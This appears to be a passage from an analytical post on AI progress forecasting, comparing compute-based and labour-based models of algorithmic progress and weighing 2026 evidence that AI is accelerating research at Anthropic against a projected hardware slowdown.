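The last two formulas give nearly the same result for a tenfold speed-up. For a thousandfold speed-up they differ by a factor of 2.4, and scarce experimental compute limits research much more in the AI Futures formula. Halving that compute also slows research more as labour gets faster. In the AI Futures formula, the loss rises from 20% at today's labour speed to 26% when labour is a hundred times as fast. The forecasters are very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% range from 2-fold to 201-fold.

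Kwa found that the weight on labour barely changes the automation date in the simpler model, because labour and compute both grow quickly. The weight would matter more if one of them stalled, as compute would in a hardware slowdown.

### What happened in 2026

The link between compute and the time horizon had weakened even before AI did much research. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold a year, while spending on compute rose no faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that METR's trend accelerated by only 40%, but that the best score on Epoch AI's own benchmark index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Either result is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality.

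The acceleration coincided with reasoning models and more training by trial and error, which may have given a temporary boost. If longer reasoning was the main cause, as the researcher Toby Ord argues, the pace should soon fall back. Gains from longer reasoning would also have raised compute per worker.

The best evidence on AI's contribution comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline already includes most of the earlier acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

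Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The compute-only equation therefore does not describe the past year at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues had said the equation would hold only until research labour began to drive progress by itself.

In the compute-only model, training compute supplies about half the growth in effective compute, so algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress with the same compute. Cotra (2026) uses similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and gets two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, AI has to speed up researchers' labour by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.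 Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

With equal weights, the AI Futures formula also requires a twelvefold increase for a threefold gain. This agreement is fragile, because a small change in measured progress changes Cotra's result a lot. When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. At 1.4-fold, Cotra's method gives a labour speed-up of only about 3.3-fold before the adjustment for harder ideas.

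Other evidence from 2026 is mixed:

- METR (2026) reported in February that its new experiment on programmers' productivity had become unreliable, since many developers refused to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI's benefit look too small.
- *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. If that relationship held for larger gains, doubling progress would take a tenfold speed-up in engineering, close to Cotra's figure.
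- Kwa (2026) inferred in July that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, who were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

On this evidence the AI Futures model looks too slow. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its developers, AI makes coding ten times as fast in May 2030. If the Anthropic estimates are right, the company reached a similar speed-up more than three years earlier. The comparison is loose because it compares coding speed with all research labour, and people have in the past overestimated how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed *GATE*, had also expected a smaller speed-up, with progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

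### A hardware slowdown with AI doing research

The formula in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix can account for AI researchers if labour growth includes them. Suppose compute has been growing 3.5-fold a year and AI makes effective research labour grow tenfold a year. Cotra's estimate would imply roughly this labour growth if the whole speed-up arrived within twelve months. Under these assumptions, the time horizon grows 1.6 times as fast as with human staff alone, which is within METR's range. The next table shows what happens if compute growth halves.

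| Source of algorithmic progress | Fall in the time horizon's growth |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 50% |
| Compute and human staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 42% |
| Compute and AI-assisted labour growing tenfold a year regardless of chips | 26% |
| The same, but AI researchers multiply more slowly when chips do | 39% |

(The second row is slightly below the published 45%, which seems to rest on faster growth in compute.)

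The last row is more realistic than the third because AI researchers also run on chips, so AI labour softens a hardware slowdown less than it first appears. A tenfold error in compute per worker changes none of these percentages, because it changes the number of AI researchers at a given date but not how fast that number grows.

All of this assumes that experiments don't become a harder limit as research labour multiplies. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed.

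Timing may matter more than any of these percentages. OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth begins around 2028. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The slowdown would then come too late to affect the date. If experiments limit research before then, much of the progress toward superintelligence would still remain to be made when compute growth slows, and delays of several years become plausible again.
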